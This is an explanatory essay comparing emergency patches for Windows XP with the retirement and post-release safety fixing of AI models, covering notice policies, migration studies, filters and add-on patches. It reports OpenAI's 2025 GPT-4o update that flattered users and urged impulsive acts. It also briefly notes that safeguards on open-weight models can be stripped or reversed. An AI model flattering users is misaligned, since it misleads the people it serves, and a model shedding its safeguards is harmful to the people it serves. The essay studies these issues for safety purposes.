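Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear some of the consequences. Ars Technica objected to patching XP mainly for this reason. In 2014, IT staff had been asking for money to replace XP, arguing that there would be no more patches. Microsoft released another three weeks after support ended. Ars Technica complained that this had turned those staff into "liars" and rewarded the managers who had expected Microsoft to give in. It republished its essay in June 2017, when Microsoft patched XP again.

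Bradley doesn't think Microsoft owes anyone these patches, but she seems to count on getting them. She told Computerworld that whenever customers were really getting hurt, Microsoft "does the right thing and protects us". Her comment is slight evidence that people come to expect such patches.

An owner who knew how rare emergency patches are would not rely on them. Microsoft released only four for XP, which had needed 45 security bulletins in a single year before support ended. Someone who postponed an upgrade because of the WannaCry patch was still exposed to nearly every other vulnerability. But a manager who sees only a headline about Microsoft patching XP might postpone upgrading. This risk doesn't apply to the owner of a scanner that can't be upgraded.

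The available figures provide some evidence about whether the XP patches slowed migration, but not enough to be sure. They come from two similar companies, StatCounter and Net Applications, whose counts miss machines that rarely go online.

Net Applications and StatCounter disagreed about how fast Windows XP lost market share after the patch of May 2014. Net Applications had shown XP losing at least a point a month since February, but its figure barely moved between May and June (Bekker, 2014, *Three Months After Support Deadline, Windows XP Still No. 2*). Ars Technica would have predicted this. StatCounter, however, had XP falling by more than a point a month, from 18.6% in March (StatCounter, 2014, *XP users 'sleep walking' into potential virus and security minefield*) to 12.9% in August (Bekker, 2014, *Windows 8 Use Overtakes XP Worldwide*). In October, Net Applications' figure dropped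 by 6.7 points, more than in the rest of the year put together (Bekker, 2014, *October Saw Dramatic Slide in Windows XP Usage*). A drop that large makes it hard to conclude much from one flat month.

Net Applications' figures for 2017 are no easier to interpret. Neowin reported XP's share as 5.66% in May, the month of the WannaCry patch. Neowin's *Windows 7 loses market share in latest reports* (2017) shows it back up at 6.94% in June, even though large numbers of people did not go back to XP that month.

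StatCounter's figures are steadier. XP's share of Windows PCs fell from 9.36% to 5.93% during 2016 and from 5.72% to 3.6% during 2017, a loss of about 37% of its starting share each year, according to Windows Report's *14 years of Windows Market Share History*. Neowin's StatCounter figures imply that XP's share was about 5.1% in May 2017. The decline therefore sped up after the patch, from roughly 3% of the remaining share a month between January and May to roughly 5% a month between May and December.

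Those figures are evidence against a large slowdown in upgrading, but they can't rule out a small one. The patch came out on the same day as the attack, and fear of the attack may have sped up upgrades more than the patch delayed them. *Cyberattacks, Hackers and Hygiene in Charts* (He, 2017) also notes that XP's decline had slowed in the years before the attack, and the 2014 patch might have contributed a little.

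### A worked comparison

Even a small slowdown in upgrades could matter. The benefit of an emergency patch is the number of machines × the share whose owners install it × the chance of an attack that the patch would stop × the harm to the owner and others. The cost is what the vendor spends on the release, plus the losses from upgrades that people put off because of it. All the numbers below are invented. The last column shows the break-even value if nothing else changed.

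| Input | Invented value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Machines running the old version | 10 million | 2.5 million |
| Share whose owners install the patch | 20% | 12.5% |
| Chance of an attack that the patch would stop | 1% | 0.625% |
| Harm per attacked machine | $800 ($400 to the owner, $400 to others) | $500 |
| Cost of making and releasing the patch | $2 million | $8 million |
| Share of owners who put off an upgrade | 2% | 3.5% |
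| Extra harm from each postponed upgrade | $40 | $70 |

The benefit is 10 million × 0.20 × 0.01 × $800, or $16 million. Postponed upgrades cost 10 million × 0.02 × $40, or $8 million, and the release costs another $2 million. The patch is worth releasing because its benefit exceeds these costs by $6 million.

The patch is worth its cost only if the calculation includes the harm to others. Counting the owners' losses alone would reduce the benefit to $8 million. The cost of writing the patch matters much less. An AI tool that wrote it for free would save at most $2 million, and a patch that took six months could cost up to four times as much as this one and still be worthwhile, if it arrived in time.

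The chance of attack is the input most likely to reverse the answer, because it varies so much from one flaw to another. If the chance were 0.01% instead of 1%, the benefit would be only $160,000. That is a good reason to reserve emergency patches for flaws that attackers are already using or that a worm could exploit. The formula probably also overstates the patch's benefit somewhat, since the people who install it tend to be careful and may be at less risk than average.

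The share of owners who put off upgrading is the hardest input to measure, and the answer reverses if it rises from 2% to 3.5%. If the old version ran on 5% of all PCs, those extra owners would make up less than 0.1% of PCs, far too few to notice in StatCounter's figures. People who fear moral hazard and people who dismiss it could therefore accept all the evidence on XP and still disagree about the patch.

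If each postponed upgrade also cost the vendor a $100 sale, the vendor would lose $20 million in sales on top of the $2 million for the release. Nearly all of the $16 million benefit would go to its customers and to strangers. A vendor that considered only its own money would refuse to release the patch, even though releasing it would be better overall.

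## What end of support means for an AI model

Owners of Windows XP could keep using it after support ended, but most users of an old AI model can't do the same, because the model runs on someone else's computers.

### Hosted and open-weight models

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A hosted model's weights stay on the servers of its developer or a cloud company. People use it over the internet, either in a product such as ChatGPT or through an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run.

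Retiring a hosted model means shutting it down. Everyone who uses the service loses access on the same day, so few people go on running the model unsupported. The developer of an open-weight model can stop working on it and release a successor, but can't switch off the copies that people have already downloaded. Those copies, like copies of Windows XP, will work for as long as someone has a computer that can run them.

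The developer of a hosted model can also correct it for everyone at once. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault that had made two of its GPT-6 models worse at understanding images, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. Customers didn't have to install anything. If the same fault had been in an open-weight model, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and hoped people would download it.

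### How much notice developers give

OpenAI puts each model in its API into one of three states. An active model has no announced retirement. A deprecated model has a shutdown date but works until then. After shutdown, the model no longer accepts ordinary requests. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for generally available models, at least three for specialised variants and image models, and as little as two weeks for models marked "preview". It may give less notice when safety or compliance requires it.

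In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* still used another term, "legacy", for models that "no longer receive updates". By mid-November OpenAI had dropped the word. It had also shortened its notice for image models, from about six months for several of them in June to three months for GPT-Image-2 in November, less than seven months after that model came out.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model and usually gives little more. Its *Model deprecations* shows 61 days for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60 for Claude Opus 4.5, both in the autumn of 2026. Customers can plan further ahead because Anthropic also publishes a date before which it will not retire each active model, usually about a year after release.

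*When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) explains that Google publishes an "earliest" shutdown date for each generally available Gemini model and gives at least two weeks' notice before shutting down a preview model. The earliest date can change, as it did when Google postponed the end of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 31 March to 1 June 2026.

Cloud companies that host other developers' models have their own rules. Microsoft's service, Foundry, has five stages: preview, generally available, legacy, deprecated and retired. Databricks, a data company that also hosts models, sets out its stages in its *AI models maintenance policy*. The companies use "legacy" in different ways, so customers learn little from the word alone.

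| Company | What "legacy" means | Notice before shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, until 2026 | The model no longer receives updates | At least six months for most models |
| Anthropic | The model no longer receives updates and may be deprecated | At least 60 days |
| Microsoft Foundry | Microsoft intends to deprecate the model, but customers can still start using it | Four and a half months from legacy status for a group of models due to retire in July 2026 |
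| Databricks | Only customers who used the model in the previous 30 days keep access | 30 or 90 days from deprecation |

In early December 2026, Anthropic listed every current and recent model as active, deprecated or retired, and none as legacy. In practice, its models seem to go straight from full support to having a retirement date.

Support also covers less for a model than for an operating system. Once a model in Foundry becomes generally available, its weights no longer change. Microsoft may patch flaws in the software that runs the model, but those patches "don't affect model outputs". Customers often want the model to stay the same because they have tested their own programs with one version. For the same reason, OpenAI and Anthropic sell dated versions called snapshots. A customer can use a fully supported model for a year without its behaviour changing, and may lose little when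 support ends except the assurance that the model will remain available.

Support periods for models are short. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, rechecked a list of 22 model retirements by three providers. The median time from release to retirement was about 16 months, and 17 of the 22 models lasted less than two years. By comparison, a PHP branch gets four years of support, and Windows XP had more than twelve. The list of retirements is incomplete, but the gap is large enough that adding the missing ones would not close it.

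### The shutdown of 23 October 2026

On 22 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down a large group of models on 23 October. The group included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini and the oldest snapshot of GPT-4o. Kim calls the announcement the largest such notice to date.

The shutdown almost certainly went ahead. *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026) reported four days later that OpenAI had switched the models off. The community tracker endoflife.date lists 23 October as their end date, and by mid-November OpenAI had removed them from its list of upcoming shutdowns. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for the shutdown, although it has one for the August shutdown of the Assistants API, a service for building AI assistants.

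Some newspaper-style summaries of "the end of GPT-4" overstate what happened, as Batista warned, because other models in the GPT-4 family kept working. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it will shut down the remaining snapshots of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, only three months later. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and gave no reason for the shorter notice. OpenAI's rule has an exception for safety and compliance, but the company didn't invoke it.

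### Where old models outlive their support

Retirement ends most use of a hosted model, but an old model can keep running in several ways after its developer stops supporting it.

The most common form of end of support is the waiting period before shutdown. GPT-4 kept answering requests for six months after OpenAI announced its shutdown. The main snapshot dated from June 2023, so by its last day customers were using a version more than three years old. A safety fix is a change to the model or the system around it that reduces a harmful behaviour found after release. Such fixes are easiest in this period because the developer still controls the model and can reach every user.

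A model can also stay available longer on one service than on another. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud's service have their own retirement schedules, separate from Anthropic's. Ku and Siddiqui found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5 remained on Google Cloud after Anthropic retired them in February 2026. Databricks lists Claude Sonnet 4 as available until 9 October 2026, nearly four months after Anthropic's own date.

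The model named on a service isn't always the one that answers. If a developer gives Databricks too little notice, Databricks may redirect requests to a similar model that costs the same and works with customers' existing programs. Between 26 March and 7 June 2026, it sent requests for Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those customers got a newer model without asking for one, much as Reclaim Hosting's customers got a newer version of PHP.

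Some customers can pay to keep a model running. OpenAI may sell a developer dedicated capacity, meaning servers reserved for one customer, to use a model after its shutdown date. Its sales team handles these requests, and the company publishes no price. An earlier version of Databricks' *Generative AI models maintenance policy* let customers move to dedicated capacity to use a model "past its end-of-life date". Databricks now retires dedicated capacity too, though it has sometimes done so much later than ordinary access. It withdrew ordinary access to Meta's Llama 2 70B in October 2024 and dedicated access in February 2026. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.2, which it retired or scheduled for retirement more recently, both kinds of access end on the same day.

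Dedicated capacity resembles Microsoft's paid extended support, but a company that buys it from OpenAI is paying to keep a model running that would otherwise stop, whereas an organisation that buys Windows 10 updates is paying for fixes to a system that would run anyway. Neither OpenAI nor Databricks promises new fixes as part of the deal.

Open-weight models last longest. OpenAI released two of them, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, and its hosted model GPT-5 two days later. GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December 2026. endoflife.date lists no end date for the open-weight models, and OpenAI couldn't enforce one. When a cloud company stops hosting an open-weight model, as Databricks did with Llama 2, customers can still download the weights and run them elsewhere.

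Nobody knows how many people do this. Sites that distribute weights count downloads, but a company may download a model once and use it to serve a million people, while an automated test may download the same file every night without ever prompting the model. Download counts also don't show when someone stops using a model. Statcounter's estimates included Windows XP machines, but a model on a private server may never contact anything that could count it.

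Many old models remain in use as the basis for newer, fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a particular task, such as answering a company's customers. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions of its hosted models on the same day as the originals. But someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model gets a separate set of weights, often under a new name. The new model may keep weaknesses of the original long after the original's developer has replaced it, and its users may not know which model it came from.

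### How late customers move

Kim's study is the best evidence of what customers do when a provider retires a hosted model. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, for commits (saved code changes) that replaced a retired model. From 2024 to September 2026, there were 22,555 such commits in 17,703 projects. Kim matched 5,139 of them to official retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To measure timing, Kim used the 3,933 of these that concerned models or services that had already shut down.

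Two people then read 300 of the matched commits and found that only 62% were moves away from a retired model. The rest were mostly updates to lists of models, or had nothing to do with a migration. After adjusting for this, Kim estimates that programmers made 82% of the changes after the shutdown date, with a likely range of 79% to 84%. The median change came 39 days after shutdown and 158 days after the announcement.

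Among the genuine changes made after shutdown, the readers classed 40% as repairs to a working product and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no fault, so the 82% figure doesn't mean that 82% of programs broke. Some programmers had probably stopped using the model earlier and were only tidying their code, and others may have had a program that nobody was using. The study also misses people who never replaced the model and people whose notes didn't name it.

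Longer notice seems to help, although the evidence is less tidy than Kim's summary suggests.

| What shut down | Notice in days | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 62 | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 Vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o Realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
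| Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Programmers made 14% of the changes late when they had one year's notice (the paper's abstract gives 13%), and between 79% and 98% late when they had 60 to 114 days. But six months' notice for GPT-4 Vision had the same result as two months' notice for Claude Haiku 3.5. The case for long notice depends heavily on the Assistants API, where programmers also had more reason to start early because replacing it meant rewriting part of a program, while replacing a model often means changing a name.

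In Kim's analysis of individual commits, a notice period about 2.7 times longer is associated with roughly three-quarters lower odds of a late change. Across the 13 retirements, the correlation is −0.53, and chance alone would produce one at least that strong about 6% of the time. The second calculation is the better guide because the thousands of commits share only a dozen or so notice periods, so the commit-level analysis can't separate the effect of notice from other differences between the retirements.

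Most of the changes were small. Programs that only sent text to the model needed a median of six new lines, though fine-tuned applications needed 693 because their owners had to start again from a different model. In 94% of cases, the old model's name was written into the program. Kim found no sign that popular projects moved earlier than obscure ones, or that going through one retirement made a project act sooner before the next. Only 8% of the projects that named a new model switched to a different provider.

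A program can also fail without anyone noticing. In about 8% of the genuine migrations, the program had hidden the error, for example by returning an empty result or an apology. One program that identified dog breeds had answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

People who stayed on Windows XP after support ended risked an attack that no patch would stop, while customers who are slow to leave a hosted model mostly risk an outage when it shuts down. Before shutdown, though, these customers' situation is more like that of XP's users, because many apparently stay on the old model until the last day. If someone finds a dangerous behaviour in a deprecated model, its developer can't assume that the customers have already left.

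### What customers lose when a model retires

Moving to a new model can change the results as well as the code. The hosting company Groq recommends OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a replacement for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Ku and Siddiqui looked at 50 test cases that several models, including these two, had each approved or declined. The replacement's decision differed from Llama's in 19 cases (38%), and the number of approvals fell from 23 to 6. The two models ran with different settings, which may explain some of the gap. Random variation explains little of it, because a model rarely changed its decision when the researchers repeated a question.

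A customer who moves from Llama to the recommended replacement may therefore start declining people the old model would have approved. The customer has to check whether the new decisions are better or worse, but Kim found that only 4.5% of the commit messages mentioned any evaluation.

People who talk to a model every day can lose a conversational style they like, which is harder to test. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was the default model in ChatGPT for 451 days. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, then brought it back after users objected. OpenAI (2026) explained that some paying users had wanted more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which is 100,000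 people for every 100 million daily users.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied the campaign to keep it. Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026. About 23,000 of the posts gave a reason for keeping the model, and some gave two:

- 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship with the model.
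- 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers.
- 29% argued that users had a right to be consulted or to choose.
- 28% argued that no other model was an equal replacement.

About 27,600 posts contained a demand. The most common demand, in 46% of them, was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility for its decisions. Another 42% contained a demand for access to GPT-4o, and only 1% contained one for compensation or a similar remedy.

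Of the posts that made a demand, 21% objected to changes in how the model behaved while it was still available. In September 2025 an OpenAI manager had confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI presented this routing as a safety measure, but some users felt that it took away the model they had chosen. A safety fix can therefore remove some of what users value in an old model, even if the developer never retires the model.

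The study can't show how common these feelings were, because people who use a campaign's hashtag mostly support it, and the average account posted nearly ten times. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of the model in dispute, sorted the posts into categories. Wu has so far checked only how it sorted the reasons, using a sample of 200 posts, and found moderate to good agreement between one human reader and a group of five models. The percentages are best read as a rough ranking of what campaigners cared about.

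There was also a safety case for retiring GPT-4o. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering, and it later listed less "emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements, as Wu recounts. One member of its technical staff publicly called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned, meaning it didn't reliably behave as its developers intended. If that was right, some of the attachment campaigners described was part of the problem. But two weeks is short notice for people who depend on a model emotionally, and programmers using GPT-4o through the API kept it for most of another year.

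### Keeping the weights

A developer can retire a model without destroying it. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so that it could make the models available again. It also questions each model about its retirement, partly because it is unsure whether models have interests that matter morally. Stored weights don't help a customer whose program has stopped working, but they let the company go back to an old model if researchers later find a problem that its successors might share.

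Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to others on request through the API. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic said it couldn't do this for every model because the cost rises roughly in line with the number it keeps running. Microsoft has no real equivalent of this cost for Windows XP, because users supply their own computers and electricity.

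Publishing the weights would move that cost to the people who want the model. In Wu's study, 3.5% of the posts that made a demand asked for long-term preservation or independent use, which included open weights. OpenAI could meet these demands by releasing GPT-4o for download, and researchers could then study it for as long as they liked. But if someone later found a serious danger in the model, OpenAI couldn't correct or withdraw the downloaded copies.

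## What a safety fix for an old AI model would consist of

Microsoft repaired the flaw behind WannaCry by correcting a calculation in Windows. Developers can seldom fix a language model this way, because a harmful tendency usually arises from many of the model's weights together. They can make the harmful behaviour rarer, but most methods can also change answers that were fine.

### A wrong line of code and a harmful tendency

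The security company Check Point traced the Windows flaw to a single line of code that recorded a size incorrectly. The line updated only two of the number's four bytes, so a size that should have shrunk could grow instead. The NSA's tool also relied on other bugs, but code that updates all four bytes gets this calculation right whatever an attacker sends.

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer nine times and a dangerous one the tenth. A fault in a model is therefore measured as a rate. If a model gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 200 answers to a certain kind of question, and users ask 100,000 such questions a day, it gives 500 dangerous answers a day. A fix that cuts the rate by 90% still leaves 50. Testing also can't easily show that the rate has reached zero. A tester who sees no dangerous answers in 300 tries can be 95% confident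 only that the rate is below about 1%.

The weights that produce a model's bad answers also help produce its good ones, so a model trained to refuse questions about poisons may also refuse a parent who asks which garden plants are poisonous. Some software is just as hard to repair, because a large improvement in security often requires a new design, as Bellovin pointed out. But the XP patch was an easy case, and fixes for old models will rarely be as easy.

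### Five measures

A developer has five main ways to reduce a harmful behaviour after release.

| Measure | Who can apply it | Main cost | What it might break | Does it reach downloaded copies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Whoever runs the model | Extra computing on every request | Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Only if the person running the copy installs them |
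| Changed instructions to the model | Whoever runs the model or builds a product on it | Very little | Tone, and answers on other subjects | Only if that person adopts them |
| Retrained replacement weights | The developer, or anyone with the weights, data and hardware | Training and a full round of tests | Anything the model does | Only if that person downloads them |
| A small add-on set of weights | The developer, or anyone with the weights, data and hardware | Much less training, but the same tests | Fluency, harmless requests and other add-ons | Only if that person installs it |
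| Withdrawal | The developer or a hosting company | Customers must move to another model | Every program that uses the model | No, though it can stop new downloads from official sites |

A filter blocks some of a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a lightweight check that reads the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful filter. The system adds about 1% to the compute required. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), it refused 0.05% of real traffic and used one-fortieth as much compute as the baseline filter. An earlier version had made Claude refuse more harmless questions.

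Given those figures, filtering an old model would probably be practical too, although a check that uses one model's internal activity would have to be retrained for another. Filters work well for faults that are recognisable in a single exchange, such as giving instructions for a weapon. They work much less well for flattery, because a flattering answer may contain no sentence that a filter should obviously block.

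Filters offer little protection once a model is available for download, because anyone who runs it can trivially switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which deters many casual misusers, but determined people can still find copies elsewhere (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026).

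### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI used two of these measures in April 2025, when it reversed an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. It had begun sending the retrained model to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should.

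Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. OpenAI meant this to reduce most of the harm quickly but gave no figures for how well it worked. On Monday the company began returning users to the previous version, which it did over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the old version back overnight and that paying users would follow later on Tuesday.

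ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, and none of them had to install anything. The repair reached all users about two days after OpenAI decided on it. By comparison, many organisations had not installed the free Windows 7 patch 59 days after its release.

The fault came from retraining. OpenAI had combined several changes that looked good separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together these changes weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for flattery, and it released the update anyway. A developer who retrains an old model to remove one fault could introduce another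 in the same way.

The reversal worked because OpenAI had a recent version without the worst of the problem. If a model has had a fault since its first release, there is no better version to go back to, and the developer must change the model or add safeguards around it. The episode is good evidence of how fast a developer can fix a hosted model. But because GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time, the episode is weak evidence of how much effort a developer would put into a model it was about to retire.

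Casper and colleagues contrast the episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that model in this way.

### Add-on patches

A small add-on is the fix most like a software patch, because the developer can publish it as a separate file and the user can remove it. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) describes one made from 50 "virtual tokens", which are learned sets of numbers that the software places before the user's input. The researchers trained the tokens in two stages, first to make the patched model imitate a safer model's answers, and then to make it prefer those answers over the original model's worst ones.

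The add-on for Llama-2-7B takes up 4.71 megabytes, while the full model takes up about 13 gigabytes. Training the add-on took about 1.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 96 hours to retrain the model. This comparison understates the computation a little, because the add-on learned from a safer model that someone had already trained. But the safer model can come from a different family, so one safe model could help patch several old ones.

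The researchers tested three models on prompts chosen because they tend to provoke toxic language. Each model answered every prompt 25 times, and the table gives the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic answer.

| Model | Original | With a written instruction to be safe | With the add-on | Safer retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
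| Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

The add-on worked far better than the written instruction and, for two of the models, better than retraining. But it did not eliminate toxic answers, and Llama-3-8B still gave at least one to nearly half the prompts. The patched models also wrote less fluently. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to another language model, rose from 8.0 to 14.4 for Llama-3-8B.

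In a separate test, the researchers trained three models to follow ordinary instructions, which also led them to comply with harmful ones. Each model was then given 320 harmful requests. Without a patch, the models complied with 68% to 70% of the requests. A written instruction reduced this to between 28% and 57%, and the add-on reduced it to 0%. A model that refused everything would also score 0%, so the result is little evidence of how the add-on would affect ordinary requests.

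Add-ons also interfered with one another. In another experiment on Llama-2-7B, the model still gave toxic answers to 43% of prompts with an add-on against toxic language. Averaging that add-on with one against gender bias raised the figure back to 100%. Training a single add-on on both problems in turn, the best method the researchers found, left it at 58%. Windows users can normally install this month's patch on top of last month's, but a developer that fixed a second fault in an old model this way might have to redo the first fix.

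*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) addresses a problem peculiar to open-weight models: other people have fine-tuned them into many different versions. The method finds the average difference between an original model's internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, then makes a small change to the weights that strengthens this difference. For a small model, finding the difference takes one or two minutes on a single processor. The file containing the change can be applied to any version fine-tuned from that original.

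Each model received four scores: one each for refusing harmful requests, refusing to help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general ability. A higher score is better on all four.

| Average change after patching | Eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B | Four versions of Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | +8.5 points | +5.6 points |
| Refusing to help with cyberattacks | +2.9 | +3.1 |
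| Accepting harmless requests | −2.1 | −7.6 |
| General ability | 0.0 | −2.5 |

On the small Llama models, the patch more than made up for the safety that fine-tuning had removed. On the larger Qwen models, the losses slightly outweighed the gains. These results are averages, and three of the eight Llama versions got worse overall. One of those three lost 1.8 points, but gained 0.5 when the patch was built with a different set of harmless prompts. Anyone who installs such a patch therefore has to test it on their own version.

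These scores are fairly rough. Three AI models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. Using just one of the judges could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. The test prompts also came from the same collections as the prompts used to build the patch, which probably raised the patch's scores.

Han and Takahashi warn that attackers could also reverse the patch's direction to make a model refuse less, much as criminals study a Windows patch to find the flaw it repairs. The added danger seems small, because anyone with the original weights can calculate a similar direction, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of text models to disable their safeguards.

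### Why customers pay for behaviour that stays the same

A safety fix has to change what a model produces, but many customers pay for a model whose output won't change. On Foundry, Microsoft patches only the software around a generally available model and leaves the model's answers unchanged. Such a patch could stop an attacker from breaking into the server, as a Windows patch would, but it could not stop the model from giving dangerous advice.

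A safety fix can do harm if a customer's program depends on the model's old behavior. Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort patients' messages into "urgent", "routine" and "billing", and the developer then makes the model more cautious about medicines. When a patient writes about an overdose, the model now replies with a paragraph of advice. The clinic's program expects one of the three words, so it sets aside a message that the old version would have labeled "urgent". If the clinic had known about the change, it could have tested its program first.

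Filters fit best with a promise of fixed behaviour because they don't change the answers they let through. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models, already filters content by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. A developer can also publish the corrected model as a new dated snapshot. This protects customers from unexpected changes, but the fix reaches only those who switch, and many of them switch late.

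Customers can't always count on the stability they pay for. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 hosted models from ten companies over more than four months. The researchers asked each model for one token, roughly a word, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible tokens. If these shifted, the model or the way it was run had probably changed. They found 37 suspected changes across 29 models. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the published weights to stay the same. Two hosting companies, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied to questions but would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method can't show whether a change made the answers better or worse, and some changes may have been as minor as a new way of running the same weights.

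Abraham and Bucknall looked instead at what companies tell the public. In their study, published in August 2026, they scored nine developers on up to 29 questions about versions, changes, retirement and safety tests. The average score was 44%, with OpenAI getting the most points and Meta the fewest. Several of the results bear directly on safety fixes:

- Eight of the nine kept a public log of changes.
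- Three described changes in the behaviour of existing versions, by the study's scores, although its text gives four.
- Two pointed out which changes affected safety.
- Six repeated their safety tests and published the results when they updated a model.
- None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the published tests.

Most developers therefore do serious safety testing, but a customer usually can't tell whether the results apply to the model it is using today. The six that repeat their tests do so for major releases, and a changed instruction or a new filter might not count as a major release. One author did the scoring, and the other then checked the evidence. The study covers only what companies disclose, so a low score doesn't show that a company failed to test its changes internally.

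A model can also change while its name stays the same. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months across ten documented releases, so a customer could have used all ten without changing any code. Abraham and Bucknall suggest that companies log every change to instructions, filters or routing, and repeat their full safety tests when a change alters a model's abilities or refusals by more than a set amount.

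Software vendors have one good reason to say little about a fix: the details help criminals attack people who haven't installed it. This reason is much weaker for a hosted model, because once the developer has fixed it for everyone, describing the fault no longer puts users in danger. OpenAI did not announce the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations.

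### One fault in a hosted model and its open-weight counterpart

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, a developer sells access to an old model that it will shut down in six months, and has also published the same weights for download. A researcher finds that the model sometimes recommends ten times the safe dose of a common medicine. Each day, users ask the hosted model 10,000 questions about doses and ask the downloaded copies another 10,000. A cloud company that runs the model itself handles one in ten of the hosted questions. The table shows how many dangerous answers each version gives per day.

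| Day | Hosted model | Dangerous answers | Open-weight model | Dangerous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer finds the fault in 40 of 2,000 tests, a rate of 2% | 200 | The weights are identical, so the rate is the same | 200 |
| 2 | It adds an instruction that cuts the rate to 1.5% on its own service | 155 | It publishes a warning and the same instruction, but almost nobody has seen them yet | 200 |
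| 10 | It adds a filter that catches 90% of the remaining dangerous answers | 34 | It publishes an add-on that cuts the rate to 0.5% | 200 |
| 40 | The cloud company adopts both measures, and the fix has reached the last user | 15 | Hosting companies, which handle half the questions, have installed the add-on, and so have a fifth of private users | 110 |
| 180 | Both companies shut the model down | 0 | Nothing further happens | 110 |

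The developer starts with the same fault and the same knowledge in both cases. It reaches most users of the hosted model within ten days, and the remaining delay comes from the one company that runs its own copy. Such delays can be longer in practice. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's service had it listed until 10 September, 143 days later.

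The hosted fix also has a drawback, because its filter can block safe answers. If it wrongly blocks 1 in 200 of them, then by day 40 it stops 135 dangerous answers and about 49 safe ones a day. The developer can see both numbers and adjust the filter.

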